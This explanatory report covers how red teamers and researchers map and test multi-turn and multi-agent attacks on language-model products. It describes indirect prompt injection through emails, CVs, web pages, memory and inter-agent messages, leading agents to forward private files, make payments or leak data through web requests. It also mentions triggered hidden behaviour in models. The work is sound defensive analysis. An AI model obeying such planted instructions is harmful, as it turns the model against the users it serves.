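# How Multi-Turn and Multi-Agent Attack Paths Against Language-Model Products Are Mapped and Tested

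## How these products work and where attacks enter

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and browsers by connecting a model to software that stores conversations, fetches documents and runs tools such as email or web search. Many of these products now work as agents, meaning the model calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task, and some divide a task among several agents. Each addition gives an attacker another place to put text, and that text may cause harm several steps after it enters. Red teaming, the authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, therefore starts with learning how text moves through the product.

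### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant to compare three suppliers and email the comparison to her team. The product's software first assembles an input for the model. The input starts with system instructions, in which the developer sets out what the assistant is for, what it must not do and which tools it can call. The conversation so far comes next. The software resends this history with each call because the model retains nothing between calls. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. At the tenth turn, the input normally includes the previous nine.

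The software may then search the company's files and add the passages that best match the question to the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Stored memory works in much the same way. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's memory as essentially a specialised retrieval database that supplies past context. If the employee said in March that she distrusts one of the suppliers, a note of it can appear in the input in June.

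The model's first output is probably a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool, appends the result to the input and calls the model again. In Ji and colleagues' formal model, a round of execution starts with the user's query and ends when no agent makes another call. A single turn, as the employee experiences it, may include a dozen tool-call cycles.

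For a larger job, the product may use an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) traces a request through such a product. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the software truncates any input longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It then creates sub-agents, often three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and the limits of its task. Each sub-agent searches with its own tools and its own input, then returns its findings. The lead agent combines them, decides whether more research is needed, and passes the result to another agent that adds the citations.

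Anthropic presents this design as engineering, but it also affects security. Sub-agents condense what they read, so the orchestrator may see only a summary of a web page. In the 2025 design, the lead agent also waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish and could not steer them while they ran. In the supplier example, one supplier's page could mislead the sub-agent that reads it. The orchestrator would then receive the result as a finding from its own worker, without the page's original wording.

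### Why data can pass for instructions

All this material reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. OpenAI (2025) documents the format for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order, so tool results rank last. Software converts both the messages and their role labels into tokens. The model is trained to follow the ranking, but no separate mechanism checks that text in a tool result has only the influence its rank allows.

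The same holds beyond one developer's format. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and other data "into a unified input".

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no inherent distinction between data and instruction to enforce. Developers can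 make an attack harder by training a model to favour its instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, or by marking outside text as such, but neither method guarantees that an attack will fail.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. On this view, designers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and use ordinary software to limit what the model can then do. OpenAI's post about its browser agent, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), likewise concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. This concession carries some weight because OpenAI sells the product and has reason to hope otherwise.

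### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack paths

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, such as working instructions for a weapon. A direct prompt injection is a user's attempt to override the developer's or system's instructions. For example, a customer might talk a shop's support assistant into giving a discount that the shop's instructions forbid. This is a direct prompt injection even though discounts are harmless and no model has general training to refuse them.

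One message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) use "jailbreak" for a user who works against the intent of the model's designer, and "prompt injection" for an attacker who turns the system against the intent of its user. The shop's customer fits the first description better, though much of the security literature would call the case an injection. Anyone comparing figures from two studies should check which attacks each one counted.

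In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV instructing the system to approve the candidate for interview, and the system does so. The candidate has no access to the system, and the recruiter, who does, only asked it to score the CV.

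An attack path is the chain of steps from a place an attacker can influence to a harmful action or disclosure. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an attacker sends an email containing planted instructions, and the user asks the agent to summarise unread mail. The agent opens the message, follows the instructions and forwards the user's tax documents to the attacker. Defenders can break the chain at any step. The Atlas agent, for instance, is designed to ask the user for confirmation before certain consequential actions, including sending an email. If the user reads the request and declines, the documents aren't sent, even though the agent tried to follow the planted instructions. A test that counts such attempts will therefore give a higher number than one that counts documents sent.

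Along the way the data crosses trust boundaries, the points where it passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Ji and colleagues went through every kind of action in their formal model and derived five ways in:

- the user's query
- the result of a tool call
- a document from a retrieval database
- a message from one agent to another
- the actions of a third-party agent that nobody has verified

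The list is complete only if its assumptions hold, including the assumption that the tools come from a trusted supplier. Published threat models are broader. Each entry can also cover many sources. For a browser agent, OpenAI says hostile text may appear in places such as attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts.

### Three things that go by the name "multi-turn"

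A multi-turn attack is spread over several turns of one conversation, and each turn builds on the replies before it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's reply at turn t as a function of the new message and the whole history up to turn t − 1. The attack depends on this history. Each message may look harmless by itself, so a filter that inspects messages one at a time may not flag any of them.

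An attacker can also make repeated fresh attempts, starting a new conversation for each one. This relies on chance, because software usually picks each token of a reply partly at random. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old model, 100 times each. According to one automated evaluator, at least one attempt succeeded for half of the requests. Because every attempt was a new conversation, the result measures how reliably the model refuses, not how it behaves under gradual pressure.

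An attacker's text can also influence a later session through memory. For example, the software may save a note derived from the text on Monday and retrieve it on Thursday, in a conversation that may consist of one innocent question. Ji and colleagues classify this case under poisoned documents because they treat memory as a kind of retrieval database. That classification is sound, but it obscures the delay, which testers are likely to miss. A test that resets the product between scenarios cannot detect the effect.

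Limiting new conversations hampers an attacker who relies on repetition but does not affect a gradual attack within one conversation. Deleting a conversation's history stops an attack that depends on it but does not remove stored memory. Test scores often combine the effects of gradual pressure and repetition, since many multi-turn methods retry a failed message or start over. When Zhang and colleagues held turns, retries and total interactions fixed, some methods lost much of their apparent advantage, because the earlier scores had partly reflected how much searching each attacker was allowed to do.

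### Attack success rate and the attempt budget

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reached the goal. These two shares can differ widely. If a tester tries each of ten scenarios ten times and succeeds exactly once in each of five scenarios, the rate is 5% by attacks and 50% by scenarios. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the term misleading because jailbreak studies usually use it for the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

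They trace the confusion through a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The comparison used 392 responses per request for the higher-scoring method and one for the other. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two scores therefore measure different things and don't show which method is stronger.

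An attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker is allowed in each scenario. Its effect is easy to compute in the simplest case. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, each fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one try therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success (p = 2%), an attacker who makes 15 attempts (k = 15) has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. The same weakness would look negligible in a test that makes only one attempt.

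Because scenarios differ, the correct procedure is to apply the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to each scenario separately and then average the results. If one scenario in ten has p = 50% and the other nine have p = 0, the mean is 5%, which the formula turns into 54% for k = 15. In fact the attacker breaks about 10% of scenarios, because the weak one will almost certainly break and the other nine never will. Using a published average as p can overstate the share of scenarios that independent repetition will break, but never understate it, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises ever more slowly as p grows, so its value at the average p is never below the average of its values.

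CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, with five malicious tasks. The average attack success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, whereas the formula gives practically 100% for p = 57% and k = 25. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, and repetition helped less with those.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an even more lopsided pattern from tests with 100 tries per request. Some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a large share never succeeded. However, zero successes in 100 independent tries is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success probability of nearly 3% per try. At that rate, an attacker who can make thousands of tries could expect to succeed.

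Because success probabilities vary across requests, the attack that does better on one try can do worse over many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. The paper models the spread of probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, when the number of tries N is large, the share of requests for which every try has failed shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. From 100 tries per request, the paper's best estimator predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries to within about two percentage points on average. However, the method depends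 on the curve fitting the data, and a single Beta curve did not fit in *Depth, Not Breadth*, which had to add a separate group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, so the tenth try may have a much better chance of success than the first. The chance can also fall if the product suspends accounts that misbehave.

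A person or, more often, a program must also decide whether an attack succeeded. On three models, Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate requests into less widely used languages. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by checking for common refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but does not help an attacker.

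An evaluator can distort a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate in a one-try test is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is now the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the evaluator is right 80% of the time on both. It reports 60% for one because it counts more failures as successes than it misses real successes, and 46% for the other because it does the reverse.

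### Fixed tests, adaptive attackers and the product around the model

A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks that testers replay against each model. It takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and shows whether a new version has become worse at resisting known attacks. An adaptive attacker is a person or model that changes the attack in response to what the target does.

Attacks adapted to a particular target can succeed far more often than existing ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the agent described above using some of the user tasks in a simulated workplace, then tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest attack in the existing collection. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of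 these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that emphasise the user's own task or mark trusted text, static attacks had succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while an adaptive search succeeded in over 95%.

These attackers had a lot of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues say they were not studying how hard any particular defence is to break. Their results show that the defences fail against a determined opponent, but not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. A low score on a static set is even weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the developer has seen the set. An adaptive attack also becomes static once somebody records it and replays it against the next model.

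Testers must decide what to attack. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) distinguish the AI model, the trained core, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with data inputs, software and interfaces. Testing an early model without safeguards can inform its later training but does not show how safe the released product will be. Testers can examine the model's refusals in a version with partial safeguards. They can also examine some of the surrounding protections in a version that has them switched on.

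Claude Cowork illustrates how far a product can differ from the model it runs on. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, separate classifiers look for potential misuse in requests that concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When one of them triggers, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and handles the rest of the chat. A multi-turn attack may thus begin against one model and end against another, so a score for Fable 5 alone would be a poor guide to the outcome. The classifiers cover only those subjects, and an injected instruction to forward a private email may fall outside them. The product may be more exposed to that attack than the bare model, which has no mailbox to send from. Developers publish system cards, which report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, but the scores in them are hard to interpret without knowing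 which configuration the testers attacked. Only the live product includes every component, including abuse detection and usage-policy enforcement, and as Ahmad and colleagues note, users already have access to it by the time anyone can test it in that state.

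## Listing attack paths before testing

Before attacking a product, testers need to know which routes lead from an outsider's text to a harmful action. There are usually more routes than they have time to test, and the riskiest may not be obvious. Security engineers call identifying these routes threat modelling. The practice is older than language models, and most of its methods still apply, although some are harder to apply to agents.

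### From a diagram to a list of tests

Teams usually start with a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that use the product, the programs that process data, the stores that hold it, and arrows for the data that moves between them. The team marks each point where an arrow crosses a trust boundary. In STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, the team then checks each element for six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

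Agents fit this diagram badly because, as the security consultancy Bishop Fox points out, an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. It may also be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially malicious outsider to another. A practical remedy is to draw separate boxes for the agent's model, conversation history, long-term memory and each tool. The diagram then shows the mail tool's result crossing a boundary into the model's input, which a single box for the whole agent would hide.

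Next, the team lists the sources that an outsider can influence. The five entry points that Ji and colleagues derived are a usable checklist if the team also asks who can write to each source. For example, anyone can send text to an inbox, but only colleagues may be able to add it to a staff calendar.

The team also lists the actions that could do harm, such as sending, paying, deleting, running code or disclosing data. Whether a particular action is harmful depends on the task. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any tool call or message to another agent, including its arguments, that falls outside the minimal set needed for the user's request. If a user asks for a comparison of suppliers to be emailed to her team, sending that email is within the minimal set, but using the same tool to email the comparison to a supplier is an escalation. They acknowledge that the minimal set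 is often unknown in advance, but testers can establish it by fixing the user's task in each test and writing down which actions it requires.

Testers can trace the routes between sources and actions by searching a graph in either direction. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) worked backwards through the code of 11 agents, from operations that exercise an agent's powers to the content of "skills", packaged instructions loaded for a particular kind of task. The researchers found 1,566 call paths and grouped them into 202 sets for testing. These paths were only candidates, because the code shows where data could go, but a live run is needed to see what the agent does with it.

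Data is hardest to trace through the model. In ordinary software, an analyst can label data as untrusted and let everything computed from it inherit the label. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) notes that this method assumes a program that runs deterministically, whereas data flow in an agent is implicit in free text. If a research agent reads ten web pages and writes one paragraph, no label shows which page influenced which sentence. The cautious rule is to treat the whole paragraph as untrusted, but this will mark nearly everything a busy agent writes, so the analyst will list many more possible attack paths than actually work.

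To keep the list manageable, teams generally rank the routes by how much harm the final action could do, how easily an outsider can reach the source and what defences stand in between. They turn each route they choose into a test by fixing the point of entry, the user's task, the agents' permissions, the contents of memory, the number of attempts allowed and the event that counts as success. A good test also records where each failed attack stopped. If every attack reaches the final confirmation and fails there, the earlier defences have stopped nothing, and a later version that drops the confirmation will be exposed.

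### A worked example with three agents

Suppose a research agent reads the web, a mail agent reads and sends mail, and a payments agent pays invoices. An orchestrator connects all three. Outsiders can influence web pages and incoming mail, and the harmful actions are sending mail and paying. Leaving aside malicious users and routes that visit the same agent twice, there are four routes:

| Outside content | Agents on the route | Harmful action |
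|---|---|---|
| Web page | Research agent, orchestrator, mail agent | Sends mail |
| Web page | Research agent, orchestrator, payments agent | Pays |
| Incoming mail | Mail agent | Sends mail |
| Incoming mail | Mail agent, orchestrator, payments agent | Pays |

Three of the four attack paths pass through the orchestrator. A team that tests each agent separately will find that the research agent can't send mail or make payments, and that the payments agent reads nothing from outside. Only the mail agent can both read outside content and take a harmful action, so these tests cover only one of the four paths.

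Single-agent tests miss more routes as the product grows. Two sources and two harmful actions give 2 × 2 = 4 routes. With five agents that each read a different outside source and can each do something harmful, five single-agent tests would cover only five of 25 routes. The number of the other 20 that work depends largely on how much the orchestrator trusts its sub-agents' reports. Researchers have measured that trust in separate experiments.

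Now suppose the research agent saves notes to a memory that the mail agent later reads. This adds two routes. In the first, text from a web page can reach the mail agent through the notes and cause it to send mail. In the second, the mail agent can pass that text to the orchestrator, which instructs the payments agent to pay. The first route bypasses the orchestrator, so a filter there will not catch it. Both routes may take days to complete, so tests must leave the memory intact.

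Requiring the user to confirm every payment interrupts three of the six routes. The other three end in sending mail and remain open. Requiring confirmation for outgoing mail would interrupt those too, but the user would have many more requests to read and might start approving them unread. A filter on web content would cover four routes, but would stop only the attacks it recognised.

### What the published catalogues organise

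Several organizations publish catalogues of threats, so a team doesn't have to think up every one from scratch. The catalogues differ mainly in what they classify, which affects how useful they are for mapping attack paths.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, sorts risks. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, consists of these categories:

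- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure inter-agent communication
- cascading failures
- human-agent trust exploitation
- rogue agents

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, that the ten risks are not theoretical, but they name an example for only six. They give none for inter-agent communication or cascading failures, the two categories that most directly concern multi-agent products. The list is still a convenient plan for testing, and testers have organised at least one examination of a live product around it.

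MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, classifies what attackers do in *ATLAS* (2026). The July 2026 edition lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as initial access, persistence and exfiltration (the theft of data), along with the techniques used to achieve them. MITRE added lateral movement, or movement between parts of a system, only in October 2025. According to its entry, AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, which makes them valuable targets. Each technique has a maturity label of "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", where "realized" means that attackers have used it in real attacks.

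*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to the catalogue, and that releases are moving to a monthly schedule. Because tactics correspond roughly to stages of an attack, analysts can link techniques into a path. MITRE (2026) did this in an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques on which attackers rely. Analysts can also look for chokepoints in a product's own diagram. In the three-agent example with memory, four of the six routes pass through the orchestrator, so a control there would be useful but would miss the other two.

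The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a method called MAESTRO that divides the product into layers. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced it with seven: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The team looks for threats within each layer and then between layers. This draws attention to components that a list of attacks on the model would miss. For example, an attacker might tamper with the monitoring data so that the security team never sees the incident. *MAESTRO v2* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), released for public review in June, has ten layers in three domains, so references to a MAESTRO layer now need a version number.

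*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also uses seven layers, though not the same ones, and adds the delay between an attack's entry and the harm it does. The delay falls into four classes: within one model call, within one session, across several sessions, and without any time limit. The last class includes hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model and that waits for a trigger. Chu placed 116 papers on the resulting grid, some in more than one cell. Of 144 placements, nine (6.3%) concerned attacks on agent coordination, the ecosystem or governance that cross sessions or have no time limit. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested cross-session attacks or attacks without a time limit, at any layer.

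Chu did all the sorting alone. The search left out most conference talks and vendors' advisories, so the grid covers published research rather than attacks in general. The survey also argues that a defence that reads data from only one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is almost true by definition, but it usefully prompts designers to ask which data each control reads.

The route from a web page through shared memory to outgoing mail falls in a different place in each catalogue:

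| Catalogue | What it sorts | Where the memory route would fall |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Risks | Memory and context poisoning |
| ATLAS | Attackers' aims and techniques | Initial access, persistence, exfiltration |
| MAESTRO (2025) | Parts of the product | Data operations, agent ecosystem |
| Chu's framework | Parts of the product and delay | Tool execution and memory, across sessions |

Some researchers catalogue the attack paths themselves. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) lists five reference paths, including one from outside content through the model to a tool and one that passes between agents. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026) describes six paths that recur in multi-agent systems and warns that the same risk can arise by more than one. In the example, memory poisoning can end in an email or a payment, so a team that marks the category as tested after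 one successful defence has tested only one of the two paths.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 multi-agent threats on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic security work came first with 65.3% coverage, and none of the frameworks included five of the threats. The 65.3% figure seems to conflict with the paper's statement that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. If 65.3% is a share of the maximum three points, the average score is 1.96, just under the paper's minimum expected score of 2. The threats came from about 1,700 candidates that a language model proposed and a certified practitioner then reviewed. The prompts asked for threats that do not arise with a single model, so frameworks with a wider purpose were bound to score poorly.

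### Letting software draw the map

Threat modelling by hand is slow, and many teams fall behind. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, write that developers already have agents in production without threat models. Two recent systems automate much of the work, and they differ in whether anyone runs the attacks they propose.

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that writes attack trees from an application's source code. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and divides it into sub-goals. At some branches the attacker needs only one of the sub-goals, and at others all of them. One agent reads the code and summarises the application's services, logins and data flows. Another lists threats, and further agents build one tree per threat in parallel. A small language model matches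 each step to the most similar technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, and an agent proposes a countermeasure. Experts can correct the results at three points in the process.

On seven sample applications, ThreatForest produced 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application, in roughly nine minutes and for about $8. Ordinary code checked the form of the output, for instance whether each threat referred to a component that exists. Such checks cannot identify steps that are well formed but unrealistic, so Leo and colleagues used three language-model raters with different briefs and another agent that could lower their scores but never raise them. Human experts had a confirmatory role, and the published scores come from the models.

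The panel gave threats 0.63, trees 0.64 and countermeasures 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. It accepted only 29% of the matches to ATT&CK techniques. A judge from another model family gave the same grade as the panel only about half the time. The two were within one grade of each other 97.6% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a five-grade scale.

A single call to the same underlying model scored higher overall than ThreatForest, at 0.68 against 0.63. It had 63% of its technique matches accepted and cost $1.33, but it produced only 87 steps per application. ThreatForest's more elaborate design therefore adds breadth, but the evaluation did not measure how useful the extra steps are, because nobody attacked the sample applications and there was no list of known flaws to compare the trees with. Some of the extra steps may be routes that a person would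 have missed, and others may not work.

*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) maps attack paths and then tests them. The system builds a graph of an agent's components from its code, marks possible weaknesses and existing guardrails, and searches for routes from entry points to critical operations such as running code or changing files. A language model then writes a test of up to five turns for each route. The system runs the test in a controlled environment and checks the outcome against conditions set beforehand. Security experts review the findings.

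Across five popular open-source coding agents, AgentLens traced 70 attack paths that led to 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have entries in the public CVE register. Counting weak components would have been a poor substitute for tracing paths, since Goose had 303 flagged components but 12 paths, while Aider had 60 components and 19 paths. Running the tests also mattered. On another product, Langflow, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, whereas all the reports from a tool that only reads code were false alarms. For example, it flagged dummy keys in test files as real credentials.

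AgentLens ranks routes by a simple formula:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length.

Severity is the sum of the weakness scores along the route, and both quantities are divided by the highest value in the set. Longer routes rank lower because an attacker has more steps to complete. But Lv and colleagues tested every route, so their results do not show whether the formula would have ranked the real vulnerabilities near the top. The length penalty could also lead a team with a small budget to skip a route through memory, which is long but hard to notice.

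AgentLens carries a similar risk when it removes duplicates. It keeps only one of several routes that share an entry point, a critical operation and the same weaknesses. In the three-agent example, this could merge the two routes from a web page to outgoing mail unless the analysis had flagged a separate weakness in the memory. A defence at the orchestrator would then pass the test while the route through memory stayed open.

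### Fourteen attack vectors against six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a paper presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, turns a threat model directly into an experiment. The system tested analyses financial documents with six agents: an orchestrator and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controls some of the content that an agent processes, but not the agents themselves. Paul and Nandy listed 14 attack vectors in four categories and prepared 50 payloads for each. An attack counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. The figures below are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

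| Category | Vectors | Instructions in the prompt only | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection by the user | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Indirect injection through tool results | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Injection through messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall, as reported | 14 | 31.2% | 4.2% |

Poisoned documents succeeded most often, in 48% of attempts, and attempts by the user to redefine the task succeeded least often, in 16%. Each vector was tried only 50 times, so small differences between them could be due to chance. If the payloads were independent, an observed rate of 44% would be compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 58%. Many payloads were variations on a template, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

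The four defences work outside the prompt. Agents sign their messages and attach a record of where the content came from. A filter checks whatever enters or leaves an agent. Each agent can use only the tools its role requires, and a monitor looks for unusual patterns of communication. Signing alone cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8% but left indirect injection at 43%. The filter alone cut indirect injection to 9.5%. The monitor reduced manipulation of the orchestrator from 28% to 4.5%. Restricting tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but indirect injection still succeeded 34% of the time with that defence alone, presumably because an agent can do damage with the tools it is allowed to use.

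The results for messages between agents are puzzling. The filter is designed to inspect these messages, but on its own it left the success rate unchanged at 31%. Signing the messages lowered the rate sharply, even though a signature proves only which agent sent a message, and an agent that has absorbed a planted instruction still produces valid signatures. The drop makes sense if the test messages were forged, or if receivers used the record of origin to reject suspect content, but the paper does not establish which. Signatures alone would not block any route in the three-agent example, because genuine agents pass the text along each one.

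Paul and Nandy ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three for each vector. The overall figure of 31.2% is therefore an average of worst cases, and the average for any single model may be lower. Because all three models date from 2024, the figure is also weak evidence about current models. Weighting the categories by their number of vectors reproduces the 31.2%, but it gives 3.2% for the combined defences, where the paper reports 4.2%. The paper does not explain the difference.

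A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not adapt the payloads to the four defences. They modified those that failed early on, but only to evade the instructions in the agents' prompts. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and published defences broke down under adaptive attack in tests by Nasr and colleagues, which suggests that the difference could be large. The experiment supports the conclusion that different defences stop different categories of attack, and that instructions in a prompt are not enough. It does not establish that the remaining risk is 4.2%. It also does not show how much the defences reduce the system's usefulness, because the paper reports the added delay (4.7%) and the filter's false-alarm rate (2.3%) but not the share of legitimate tasks that the defended system completes.

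### Likelihood and missing routes

Even a map with a success rate for every route wouldn't show how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how often people try, which varies with what they stand to gain and how many of them know the method. ATLAS's maturity labels help a little, since they separate techniques seen in real incidents from those that are merely feasible, but they don't give frequencies.

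ThreatForest attaches a probability to each step and combines these probabilities to estimate the chance that an attacker reaches that step. The inputs include the similarity scores behind the technique matches, and the panel rejected most of those matches. The resulting numbers may help a team sort a long list, but they are not based on observed attacks, so the team should not report them as risk.

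Combining the success rates measured for individual steps can also be misleading. If indirect injection succeeds 43% of the time and the next agent accepts the resulting message 31% of the time, the whole route succeeds about 13% of the time, but only if the two steps are independent. An attacker who knows the route can write text intended to get past both steps, so the true rate may be much higher.

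It is even harder to judge whether a list of attack paths is complete. Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. It found 15 with no false alarms, while the underlying model alone found none, two and two in three runs. This is a good result, but AgentLens still missed a quarter of the known vulnerabilities. The result may also overstate how complete its lists are, because the test included only flaws that somebody had already found.

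The small example above has a gap of this kind. It treats the web only as a source, but when an agent requests a page, the address it sends can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Counting web requests as a harmful action raises the total from six routes to eight, adding one that starts from a web page and one that starts from incoming mail and crosses the orchestrator. Confirming payments and outgoing mail interrupts neither new route. A program searching the graph would have found both immediately if the person who listed the harmful actions had included web requests.

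## Experiments on attacks spread over a conversation

In the shortest attack path, a malicious user talks to the model without involving tools, documents or other agents, and the harm lies in what the model writes back. Researchers can test this path without building a whole product, because they need only a target, an attacker and a way of scoring the replies. The scores are hard to compare across studies, which differ in how many tries the attacker gets, how successes are counted and who judges the replies.

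### The usual design

Researchers choose a set of prohibited goals, such as obtaining malicious code or hate speech. An attacker, either a person or another language model, converses with the target model until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on turns, messages or time. A judge, also a person or a model, decides whether the target provided what the goal describes.

Tactics fall into a few broad classes. An attacker can start with harmless questions and escalate gradually, reframe a request after a refusal, give the model a persona to play, split the request into parts that look innocent, or keep its purpose ambiguous.

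Some studies use an adaptive attacker. Others script all the user's messages in advance, so the third message is the same even if the model refuses the second. A scripted conversation is therefore a static test, even though it has several turns.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of success allows the judge to read either the latest reply alone or the whole conversation. The choice affects the score because a model can refuse the final request after revealing most of the information earlier, and a judge that reads only the final reply will count this as a failed attack.

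### People against four defences

In 2024, developers had tested several jailbreak defences mainly with automated attacks that sent a single message, and the defences looked nearly perfect. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to attack four of these defences, each protecting a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The goals were 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per goal and no limit on turns, and up to three could try the same goal independently. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

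| Defence | Goals reached by people | Goals reached by at least one automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' own tests) |

People succeeded on more than 70% of goals against three of the four defences. None of the six automated attacks had reached 6% by itself against RR or LAT. DERTA was already weak, since one automated attack reached 35%. CYGNET looked stronger than RR in the automated scores, but people broke it more often.

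The red teamers had other advantages besides extra turns. They could send as many messages as time allowed, adjust how random the replies were, and leave a difficult goal to a colleague. On HarmBench, 91.6% of their successes took more than one turn, but no group of people was limited to one message. The experiment therefore shows that skilled people could defeat these defences in conversation, but not how much the conversation itself contributed. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns one-to-one.

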